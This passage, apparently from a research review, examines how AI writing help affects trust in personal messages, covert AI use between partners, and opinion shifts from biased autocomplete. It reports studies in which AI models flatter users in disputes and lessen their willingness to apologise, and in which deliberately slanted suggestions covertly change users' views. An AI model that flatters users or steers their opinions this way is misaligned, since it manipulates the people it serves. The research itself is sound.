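If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new acquaintance is warm, the apology triples the odds and raises that probability to 75%, and a label would cancel the whole gain. If they are already 95% sure that an old friend is warm, the same tripling of the odds raises the probability to about 98%, so a label would remove only about three points. Ratings on a nine-point scale aren't real probabilities, but the comparison suggests that labels do the most damage between people who barely know each other.

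Old friends, though, tend to wonder whether the other person is sorry this time rather than whether they are warm in general, and they may have little more evidence of remorse than a stranger would.

### Other people's effort and one's own

The penalty first appeared in a more commercial setting. According to Khadpe and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they knew the hosts had used AI to write their profiles. People also rated hosts lower when they only suspected them of using AI.

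Liu and colleagues (2024) studied friendships in an experiment described in the review *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026). Participants imagined getting a text that a friend had written alone, with AI or with another person's help. When the friend had help, participants saw less effort in the message, felt less satisfied with the friendship and were less certain about it. Help from a person was as damaging as help from AI, which suggests that people mind the friend handing over the work more than they mind the use of AI.

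A larger set of six studies with 3,935 people, which Vannoy and colleagues also review, complicates that reading. Readers judged the writers of love letters, bereavement cards and apologies more harshly if they had had help, and more harshly still if the help came from AI rather than a person. When the researchers explained that the writers had used AI because they cared about getting the message right, readers judged them less harshly, but the explanation didn't fully offset the effect of using AI.

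Readers can also be wrong about effort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people felt more heard when they thought a responder had tried harder, yet they rated the AI's responses as slightly more effortful than those of humans. They may have been judging effort by the length or apparent care of the text, which software can produce without effort. People still chose to hear from a human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. The study compared human responders with AI ones and didn't test people writing with AI help.

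People are more forgiving of their own use of AI writing tools than of other people's. The title of a 2023 paper by Purcell and colleagues attributes fears about these tools to "different expectations for one's own versus others' use". This is understandable because senders know how they felt and which suggestions they rejected, while recipients learn only that AI was involved.

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 young adults who had asked AI how to handle conversations. A few still thought it was insincere when other people did the same. One said it felt as if the other person was "taking a shortcut". But most saw it as a sign of effort. One woman almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her.

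That story supports the argument about effort more than it weakens it. The daughter could see that her mother had taken trouble she could have avoided. She would have learned much less from an "AI-assisted" label on a text message.

### Suspicion, disclosure and actual use

All these penalties depend on what recipients know or believe. Hohenstein and colleagues found that actual use of smart replies raised a partner's ratings, while perceived use was associated with lower ones. Assistance that nobody knows about may therefore do no harm.

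*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for that reply, from two experiments in which 1,637 people played for real money. One player received points and decided how many to send to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the stranger then chose how much to give back. Before the transfer, the stranger wrote a message asking for trust, either alone or with predictive text from a language model. The researchers varied whether the first player knew about the AI.

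In the first experiment, neither the AI help nor its disclosure made a significant difference to how many points people sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. In the second, people sent very slightly more points in response to messages written without AI, and this difference didn't depend on disclosure. Writers with AI needed less time, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

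This result seriously challenges any general claim that disclosed AI use destroys trust. However, the players were deciding whether to rely on a stranger in a single exchange of money, and Purcell and colleagues distinguish that kind of trust from the emotional kind that matters more in close relationships. Together with the experiments on labels, their result suggests that disclosure harms trust only a little when the message is a proposal, but much more when it is an apology.

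Heavy use may also lower a message's score. AI-assisted messages tended to earn fewer points the more of their text the AI had written, but most writers had used either very little AI text or almost nothing else, so the data provide little evidence about moderate use.

Even undetected use may hurt people who don't use AI. Once recipients know that anyone could have had help, they have a reason to discount every apology. John's apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one. A reader who thought an apology was equally likely to be AI-assisted or not might settle halfway, at about 0.62. Someone who had spent an hour writing to a friend would then lose half the difference between the two scores because of what other people do. Khadpe and colleagues fear that everyone will have to sound warmer and warmer to have the same effect as before. Their experiments didn't test this, and it would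 appear slowly, because it depends on what people come to assume about messages in general.

### When people blame the AI

When a sender uses a suggested reply that comes across as rude and hurts the recipient, they can both blame the software if they know it suggested the message. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) called this a "moral crumple zone", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

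Their experiment compared conversations that went well with conversations that went badly, on a standard messaging system and on one with AI mediation. After a failed conversation, participants tended to partly blame the AI and hold the other person less responsible. After a successful one, they trusted their partner more when the AI had been present. They knew about the AI in both cases, so awareness of assistance doesn't always count against a sender. The results may differ from those of the label experiments because these participants were in a live exchange rather than reading a statement of remorse.

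Whether using the tool as a crumple zone for blame protects a relationship depends on who was at fault. If the tool turned a mild complaint into a harsh one and the sender approved it too quickly, blaming the tool is partly accurate, and it gives two people who have to see each other again a way to move on. If the sender meant every word, the same explanation is an excuse, and it turns the recipient's anger away from the only party that could apologise or behave differently next time.

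The excuse gets worse with repetition. A friend can blame the phone for one hurtful message, but by the fourth, the recipient should be asking why the friend keeps sending them. A habit of blaming the software makes that question easier to avoid.

Senders may also feel less responsible for their messages. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, cite earlier work in which people felt less accountable for failed communication and blamed the AI. In their own study, 28 people wrote about something stressful and then read a version that GPT-4o had reframed more constructively. Most felt less negative afterwards, but they also felt less ownership of the new version. These accounts were written for nobody else, but if the same thing happens with AI-drafted apologies, some people are sending promises that they don't quite regard as their own.

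### What happens when a partner finds out

Experiments with a single labelled message can't show the effects of months of undisclosed use. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) gathered 131 public accounts, comments and depictions of AI use between romantic partners, including Reddit posts, videos and newspaper features. These cover apologies, arguments and love notes as well as breakups.

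People who used AI often described it as a translator. They knew they were sorry, for example, but everything they wrote sounded defensive. Wang and Luppi distinguish having a feeling from putting it into words, which they call articulation labour. The users had delegated this labour to AI and considered their messages sincere because the feeling was theirs.

Many of their partners disagreed. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and several months of apologies. The most popular comment under her story objected mainly to the lying. Another person confided in a partner, then found out that AI had generated his responses, and felt "tricked and betrayed". The discovery changed how these people saw messages they had already received and believed.

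Wang and Luppi use the term "covert triad" for a conversation that looks like it is between two people, but in which one of them secretly uses an AI to help interpret the other and decide what to say. They exclude spelling correction and synonym suggestions. One defender of the practice compared it to choosing a nice greeting card, but nobody who opens a printed card thinks the sender wrote the verse.

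The sender of a breakup text may no longer need the recipient's trust, but the message can still show whether the sender considered the relationship worth some thought. People interviewed for *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024) saw uses for AI at the end of a relationship but had reservations. One said it would feel weird to ask an AI whether to leave a partner, and another doubted that it could help with complicated feelings. A third, whom Wang and Luppi quote from the same study, hesitated to paste in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts".

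When people told their partners they had used AI, negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, though a few couples did well. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but this led to some difficult conversations, and she decided that he cared. Another couple, stuck in an argument about chores, had nothing to disclose because they used ChatGPT's voice mode together, asking it to explain each of them to the other.

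These accounts can't show how often discovery goes badly, because Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and people who found out and didn't mind have little reason to post about it. Only 26 of the 131 items came from partners on the receiving end. The accounts do establish that for some people the concealment hurts more than the borrowed wording, though recipients can't report this harm until they find out.

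### Taking the advice and writing the words

Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees avoided this problem in their close relationships by not using the AI's wording. They let it draft polite messages to bosses and tutors. With parents, friends and partners, they asked it to explain the situation and how to approach the conversation, then wrote the message themselves. Wan and Hwang call this AI-guided communication.

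One woman had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and she heard her parents' reaction as blame. The AI suggested that they were worried. She explained her feelings to them, the tension eased, and she has since told them more about her life. With this kind of guidance, the sender still writes the message, so it remains some evidence of effort. The guidance can also correct a misreading that a more polished message would not.

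About half the interviewees thought AI had improved their relationships. The rest reported little or no effect, but most of them kept using it, often to calm down. Those who found it most helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. A few suspected that its tendency to avoid conflict hid deeper problems.

Wan and Hwang recruited people who already used AI in this way, most of them Chinese and all aged 19 to 30. The researchers didn't speak to anyone who received the messages, so the parents of the woman who lost her money, for example, might give a different account.

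Guidance also lets the AI influence what the user thinks the quarrel is about, which matters more than wording. Several interviewees had turned to AI because friends and family backed them automatically. One said of her female friends that "they'll almost always take your side". She wanted an objective third party, but it is doubtful that the AI was objective.

### Advice that hears only one side

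Researchers call an AI model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this was in 11 models and how it affected people in a dispute. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

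The team tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so these rates may no longer hold. The results of the experiments on people should remain valid longer, because they depend on how people react to flattery rather than how often a particular model produces it.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the forum, then read an AI-generated reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participants' actions as either justified or unjustified.

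In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the three statements used to measure repair. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering vs critical AI | Willingness to repair, flattering vs critical AI |
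|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's friendliness | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This is the closest the research comes to studying private messages, because it concerns what people wrote, although nobody received the letters.

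These effects were the same whether or not the advice had a friendlier tone, and whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much. Notifying users that their adviser is an AI would therefore do little to protect them.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. They explain that people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The comparison therefore doesn't show that flattering AI makes people 10% less willing to repair a real quarrel than they would have been on their own.

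More apologising also isn't always better. In the imagined disputes, the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so it's reasonable to want an apology. The real conflicts in the live chat were ambiguous by design, and the critical model would have pressed participants to feel guilty even though some may have had nothing to apologise for.

Even an assistant with no tendency to flatter would be judging a conflict on one party's evidence. Suppose the person whose friend keeps cancelling asks an assistant whether they're right to be angry. They mention three cancelled dinners, but not that the friend's mother is ill or that they cancelled twice themselves in the spring. A good assistant would ask what the friend might say. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

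If the assistant then drafts the reply, the message includes its interpretation of the quarrel, such as "I need friends who respect my time." The friend pastes that into their own assistant, explains about their mother, and is told that they deserve more compassion. Each has now heard from an apparently impartial source that the other is being unreasonable. Wang and Luppi cite a study in which something similar happened to couples, until one partner said, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". They also quote a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when his girlfriend brought ChatGPT's views into their arguments.

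Users are unlikely to correct this themselves. Participants rated the flattering advice as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair, and in one experiment those who saw it as more objective were more strongly affected. Companies that train models on users' approval have a reason to keep the flattery.

An assistant can take both sides of a conversation into account. In the gun-policy experiment, the assistant restated the other person's point, which improved the conversation. Wang and Luppi mention a journalist who uploaded her entire chat history with her boyfriend and asked ChatGPT to assess it. The response described him as the better communicator. One case proves little, but ChatGPT had his own words as well as her account of them. The trade-off is that an assistant can consider the other person's side only by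 reading messages that person never agreed to share.

### Who gains, and what a compulsory label would cost

The signalling argument assumes that the sender could have written a decent message unaided, but some people can't do this reliably, or at all. A fluent speaker who uses AI for an apology saves some effort, while someone writing in their third language may be using it to avoid phrasing a request as an order by mistake.

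The evidence on these groups is indirect but fairly encouraging. In experiments reviewed by Vannoy and colleagues, people found an apology less sincere and were less forgiving when they were told AI had written it. The effect was smaller when AI had only helped with translation or grammar. In a randomised trial, people replying to someone who wanted emotional support expressed more empathy when they had AI suggestions, and those who had struggled to respond with empathy improved most. The trial measured what they wrote, but not whether the suggestions brought anyone closer.

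One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said that he had never been able to pick up on hints. He kept asking AI what to do next while getting to know a woman, and he says they are now together because of it.

John's apology scored 4.75 for warmth with an AI label, while his blaming message scored 4.08 without one. Someone whose apologies tend to come out as accusations could do better with AI help, even if the recipient knew about it. The comparison is only suggestive because the two messages belonged to different situations, but it shows that the label's penalty has to be weighed against what the person would otherwise have sent.

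A law could require apps to tell recipients about AI assistance. Purcell and colleagues noted in November 2025 that existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, did not seem to cover messages people write with a language model, which leaves disclosure to the sender. The case for such a law is that recipients want to know, people who write their own apologies would get full credit for them, and partners would be less likely to discover months of AI-drafted messages by accident.

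Labelling a message as AI-assisted would probably lower the sender's warmth rating by about one point out of seven if the message is one of thanks or apology, and their perceived competence by about half a point for any kind of message. These estimates are based on single texts from an imaginary friend. If labels appeared on everything, people might stop noticing them, which would reduce both the penalty and the benefit of labelling.

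Labels would burden some senders more than others. "Written with the help of AI" applies both to someone who had their grammar corrected and to someone who typed nothing. Senders with dyslexia or limited English would have to explain their difficulty to everyone they wrote to, or risk readers assuming the AI wrote the whole message. Some would stop using the tool, including people who benefit most from it.

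Labels would also be easy to evade. WhatsApp or Apple could label text from its own writing tools, but neither can tell when someone has retyped an answer from a chatbot on another device. Labelling would therefore penalise casual users of the built-in tools, while the most determined users would appear to have written every word themselves, and people would trust their unlabelled messages more than before.

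Voluntary disclosure of AI use doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment on intimate messages by Fan and colleagues (2026), in which a brief disclosure made up for only part of the loss in perceived effort and authenticity.

A more specific label might work better. The apology experiments suggest that recipients care about what the AI did, so "translated with AI" should count against a sender less than "written by AI". Khadpe and colleagues propose also showing the sender's effort, such as the time they spent on the message. That would restore some of the lost evidence, unless people learned to inflate the time by leaving drafts open.

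## The case that assistance changes what writers think

A label would tell the recipient that software had helped with a message. The sender already knows this, but knowing it may do little to keep the software from changing the sender's own opinions.

Suppose a woman is texting her brother about a vote on rent control and hasn't made up her mind. She types "I think it would" and stops to think. A second later, her writing assistant suggests "help families stay in the neighbourhoods they grew up in" in grey text. She can't see anything wrong with that, so she accepts it and adds a line about a cousin who had to move away. Nobody has argued with her, but the point is now in her message, supported by her own example, and when her brother asks at the weekend how she'll vote, she is more likely to say she'll vote yes.

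People know that an advertiser or a campaigner is trying to persuade them. An autocomplete suggestion is harder to recognise as persuasion because it looks like the end of the writer's own sentence, and the writer only has to decide whether to reject it. A model that produces one view more often than another makes that view easier to express, even if nobody intended it to. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) calls this latent persuasion and reports the first large test of it.

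### An assistant with an opinion about social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that offered a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The text appeared letter by letter, as if a co-writer were typing it, and participants accepted it one word at a time.

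The researchers had biased the tool by adding a hidden instruction to each draft before it reached the model. The instruction was to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the tool suggested supported the intended side.

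Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the replies. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the favourable or the critical assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue their assistant's side. Some of them were saving effort, since those who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most. But people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, still shifted about half as much.

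After the writing task, the researchers surveyed everyone to see whether their attitudes had changed as well as the stance of their text. Of the unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, while the stance of the text shifted by about 0.5.

Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

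The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked participants at the end what they had believed before they started. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier views roughly equal, yet the remembered views leaned towards the assistant's side by 14% of a standard deviation. This may be due to chance, or some people may have forgotten that they used to think differently.

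### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

In March 2026, several of the same researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances*, with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as lead author. Its two experiments answer the most obvious objections to the earlier study, namely that writers had simply learned new arguments and that nobody had recorded their opinions beforehand.

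*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. In the survey afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

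Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than unaided writers. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 meaning "not sure". An average shift of that size could mean that nearly half the writers moved one step, or that about one in nine moved all the way from no to yes. The first seems far more likely after a single short essay.

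Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, even though the list contained the same arguments. This suggests that information alone wasn't responsible, but it doesn't quite prove that writing with the tool made the difference. A person can skim a list once and forget it, whereas suggestions keep appearing where the writer is looking, so people with autocomplete may have paid more attention to the arguments.

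The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Each of the 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, when one participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested that executions should be illegal because they violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

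People who had the assistant moved from their own earlier answers towards its position, and people without it did not. Those earlier answers are much better evidence of what people used to think than their memories would be. News events between the two surveys are unlikely to explain the difference, because they would have affected both groups.

Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

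### Why a warning didn't help

The researchers expected people to resist the bias once they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

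*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which warnings failed to stop a computer's praise from affecting people. The computer praised people for their play in a guessing game, and the experimenters repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. Those people still felt better about themselves than people who got generic feedback, and they rated the computer as more competent.

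A warning about misinformation prompts readers to look for false claims, but a biased suggestion may contain none. The sentence about cruel and unusual punishment is an argument many lawyers have made. The bias lies in the arguments the assistant never offers, such as what a murdered person's family is owed, and a writer won't find those by checking each suggestion for errors. Requarth similarly distinguishes spotting a bad suggestion from noticing that your sense of the whole problem has changed.

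Warnings may still help. The experiment divided 1,097 people among its conditions, so each group probably had only a few hundred members, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The warnings were also separate from the suggestions, and Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need an alert at the moment a biased suggestion appears.

Another remedy would be to change the suggestions. An autocomplete tool could offer the woman texting about rent control two endings, one for each side, much as Google made Smart Reply include a refusal. That would interrupt her more, but it would at least show her that she had a choice.

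### How a suggested topic reaches the writer's own sentences

The experiments on attitudes show that opinions moved, but they provide little evidence about what happens while a person is writing. To study this, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that took one side (*Reactive Writers*, 2026). Straight afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session with a researcher, who paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what they had been thinking.

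Participants started with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but when they paused to compose the next sentence, suggested text appeared. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", said one trained writer, who disliked the tool so much that he tried to type fast enough to keep it from interrupting.

Most participants asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is easier than deciding what to say. Their standard for agreement was low. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another already shared the negative view in the suggestions but said she would probably have given a different reason for it without the assistant.

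After accepting a suggestion, participants made it their own by shortening it, swapping in words they used more often, or adding an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call the whole pattern reactive writing. Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked, but they did not control which ideas the assistant offered.

Suggestions sometimes influenced participants who rejected them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's positive suggestions about social media wrote rebuttals, so they kept their opinions but wrote about a subject that came from the assistant's suggestions.

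To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The logs add detail about the same people, so they aren't an independent test. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds. Based on how often unaided writers paused, the researchers estimated that those writers would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. Writers with the assistant apparently used much of the typing time they saved to read suggestions.

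Bhat and colleagues then used a language model to sort the text and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends. When a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay mentioned it were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would bring up loneliness unprompted, the first increase would raise that share to about 50% and the second to about 29%.

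The second figure is the one that matters for the claim that suggestions influence writers beyond the words they accept, but it has two weaknesses. Someone who accepted a sentence about loneliness and then added an example would count as having typed about loneliness, so the figure doesn't isolate topics whose suggested wording people had rejected. Autocomplete also continues what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness that didn't prompt the topic.

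Random assignment solves the second problem for the essays as a whole. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. These differences are hard to explain by anything other than the assistant. The evidence for the words people typed themselves is only correlational, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. But the interviews make a causal reading plausible. One person said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions.

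### Three explanations for the change in attitude

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find out why attitudes moved, and named three possibilities from older research.

The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something one has done. A woman who firmly opposes rent control might let the suggestion "though I can see it would help a lot of people" stand in a text to her brother, because it sounds reasonable. The contradiction then makes her uneasy. She can't unsend the message, so she eases the discomfort by deciding she isn't so strongly opposed after all.

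Self-perception theory holds that people with no clear opinion work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. The process involves no discomfort. For example, a man who has barely considered rent control might answer a text with the suggested reply "I'd probably vote for it". If a colleague asks for his view the next day, he may remember the text and conclude that he must be in favour.

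Biased scanning affects opinion through what a writer remembers. A friend in the same group chat rejects all the assistant's suggestions, but three of those suggestions mentioned families facing eviction. When someone asks her opinion, she thinks of those families first and doesn't think of the landlords who might stop letting their flats, so she bases her answer on what she can recall.

All three end with the writer closer to the assistant's position, but they make different predictions.

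| Explanation | Does the writer have to use the words? | Who should shift most? | What should reduce the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes | People whose message contradicts a view they held | Being able to blame the software for the words |
| Self-perception | Yes | People with weak or vague opinions | A reminder of what they thought before |
| Biased scanning | No | People who can recall few arguments for the other side | Listing opposing arguments before giving an opinion |

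The best evidence on the first two comes from an experiment without AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually higher tuition fees, and others wrote about something else. The experimenters reminded half of those arguing for the policy that they were free to refuse, and simply told the other half to begin.

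Writing in favour of the policy made people less hostile to it. Their average score rose by about 1 point, compared with 0.47 in the group that wrote about something else. But reminding people that they could refuse made no difference, and the two groups' scores rose by 1.00 and 0.97 points. Standard versions of dissonance theory predict a larger shift when people feel free to refuse, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice.

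Critics objected that the comparison was weak because even the low-choice group, who were told to begin, felt fairly free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues reply in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies supported dissonance theory even though their low-choice groups felt freer still. The reply is fair but inconclusive, since most of those studies were very small.

The replication also poses a problem for self-perception theory. People who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, which the theory doesn't predict. Yet discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change, because those who felt it most ended up least favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues mention another possibility, self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves by thinking up reasons. It is closely related to biased scanning, and it fits the interviews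 in which people took a suggested idea and found their own examples for it.

Autocomplete differs from this task in that nobody tells the writer to take a side. In the replication, though, the students' opinions changed even when they were free to refuse. This suggests that being able to ignore suggestions, a common defence of these tools, may not protect users' opinions either.

If biased scanning or self-persuasion is the main cause, that would also help explain why the warnings failed, because telling people that an assistant was biased doesn't give them the missing arguments. An experimenter could test this by asking a random half of the writers to list three points for the other side before they answer the survey. If their shift in opinion disappears, memory is the likely cause. If it remains, the experimenter could show another group which words in their text came from the software,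 which should weaken self-perception and give anyone who feels dissonance an excuse for what they wrote.

### The writers who accepted nothing

In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well. If this is right, people can be influenced by suggestions they glance at and reject, and biased scanning becomes the most likely of the three explanations.

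The result for people who refused the suggestions is also less secure than the main result. The researchers assigned people to the assistant at random, so the average for everyone who had it, including the refusers, is a fair measure of its effect. But the refusers chose to refuse after seeing the suggestions, and nobody knows which of the unaided writers would have done the same. Comparing the two groups therefore sets people who refused against a mix of people who would and wouldn't have.

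The resulting error could be in either direction. Confident supporters of standardised tests may have had their arguments ready and ignored the tool. The refusers would then have ended up close to the AI's position because they began there. In the 2023 experiment, however, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true of standardised testing, the refusers started further from the AI's position than average, and the comparison would underestimate how far they moved.

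Measuring opinions in advance, as the second experiment did, helps but doesn't remove the problem. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, because answers vary. Suppose strong opponents of fracking refuse most of an assistant's arguments for it. Asked again weeks later, they would on average look a little less opposed, even if the suggestions had no effect. In the control group, strong supporters would shift the other way and cancel this out. The group in the tuition experiment that wrote about something else may be an example of answers becoming milder. Its members began near the bottom of the scale and became 0.47 points more favourable without arguing for the policy, although hearing that the university was considering it may also have contributed.

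A fair comparison would match each writer who refused the suggestions with unaided writers who had given the same answer beforehand. A better experiment would show everyone the suggestions and disable the accept key for a random half. Because chance would decide who couldn't accept the text with a tap, any shift in that group's opinions would be hard to attribute to the kind of people who refuse suggestions. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the assistant moved opinions on average, and to treat its effect on people who refuse suggestions as likely but unproven.

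### From a rigged assistant to an ordinary one

Researchers deliberately biased all these assistants. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong bias to explore what such a tool *could* do, and they expected the leanings of most products to be less definite. Commercial models do have their own leanings. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that these varied by model and subject for issues in the Swedish election. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured the slant that models can add when they polish a person's post. But an assistant that slightly favours one side is very different from one instructed to argue for it in every sentence.

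In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side and at most 6% took the other, a gap of at least 80 percentage points. If a commercial assistant supported one side in 55% of its suggestions and the other in 45%, the gap would be 10 points. If the effect on opinion shrank in proportion, it would be roughly an eighth as large. About one extra person in every hundred would say that social media is good for society, instead of ten.

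No experiment described here tested whether the effect shrinks in proportion. If biased scanning is the cause, the effect could shrink faster, because a writer who sees arguments for both sides can weigh each suggestion against opposing ones. It could also shrink more slowly, because people who disagree with a mild assistant would have less reason to get annoyed and stop reading.

An effect that small would be almost impossible for a user to notice and hard for anyone else to find. An experiment would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A company could therefore release an assistant with a slight bias, test it on a few thousand users, find no effect on opinion, and honestly report that there was none.

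A shift of one person in a hundred hardly matters in a family chat, but it might matter in a close election if millions of people use the same model and it pushes them all the same way. Friends and relatives influence one another far more, but they disagree among themselves, so their influence partly cancels out. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election result. This argument assumes the effect lasts until polling day. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated mainly question whether small shifts last or add up in daily life.

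Whether the effect extends from essays to private messages is just as uncertain. Participants were paid to write several sentences on a public issue, with long suggestions and no real reader. Most private messages are a line or two about something else, which leaves an assistant little room to argue for a view. Firmly held views may also be harder to change. In the gun-policy chats, the assistant that rephrased messages did not measurably change people's positions, though it was designed to make them sound considerate, not to promote a side.

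On the other hand, the person who receives a message will remember it. The woman will find it harder to back away from a view on rent control that she has expressed to her brother than from one in an anonymous essay. He may also misjudge her opinions, since AI assistance can distort how readers see the writer, the subject of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If he then treats her as a supporter, she has to correct him or go along with it.

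The opinions most at stake in private messages are usually about other people. Someone whose friend has cancelled three dinners might accept the suggested reply "No worries at all!" and may later infer from their own reply that they weren't very annoyed. If the assistant instead suggested "I need friends who respect my time", they might accept that and start going over every other time the friend let them down. The experiments on essays didn't test for this effect. A researcher could do so by measuring how people feel about a friend before and after they answer a difficult message, with suggestions that lean towards forgiveness for some participants and towards grievance for others.

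## The case that effects on opinion are small outside the laboratory

In the autocomplete experiments, people reported their opinions minutes after they finished writing. A woman who texts her brother about rent control may not vote until three months later. By then she will have talked to her neighbours, read campaign leaflets and sent her brother several hundred messages about other things.

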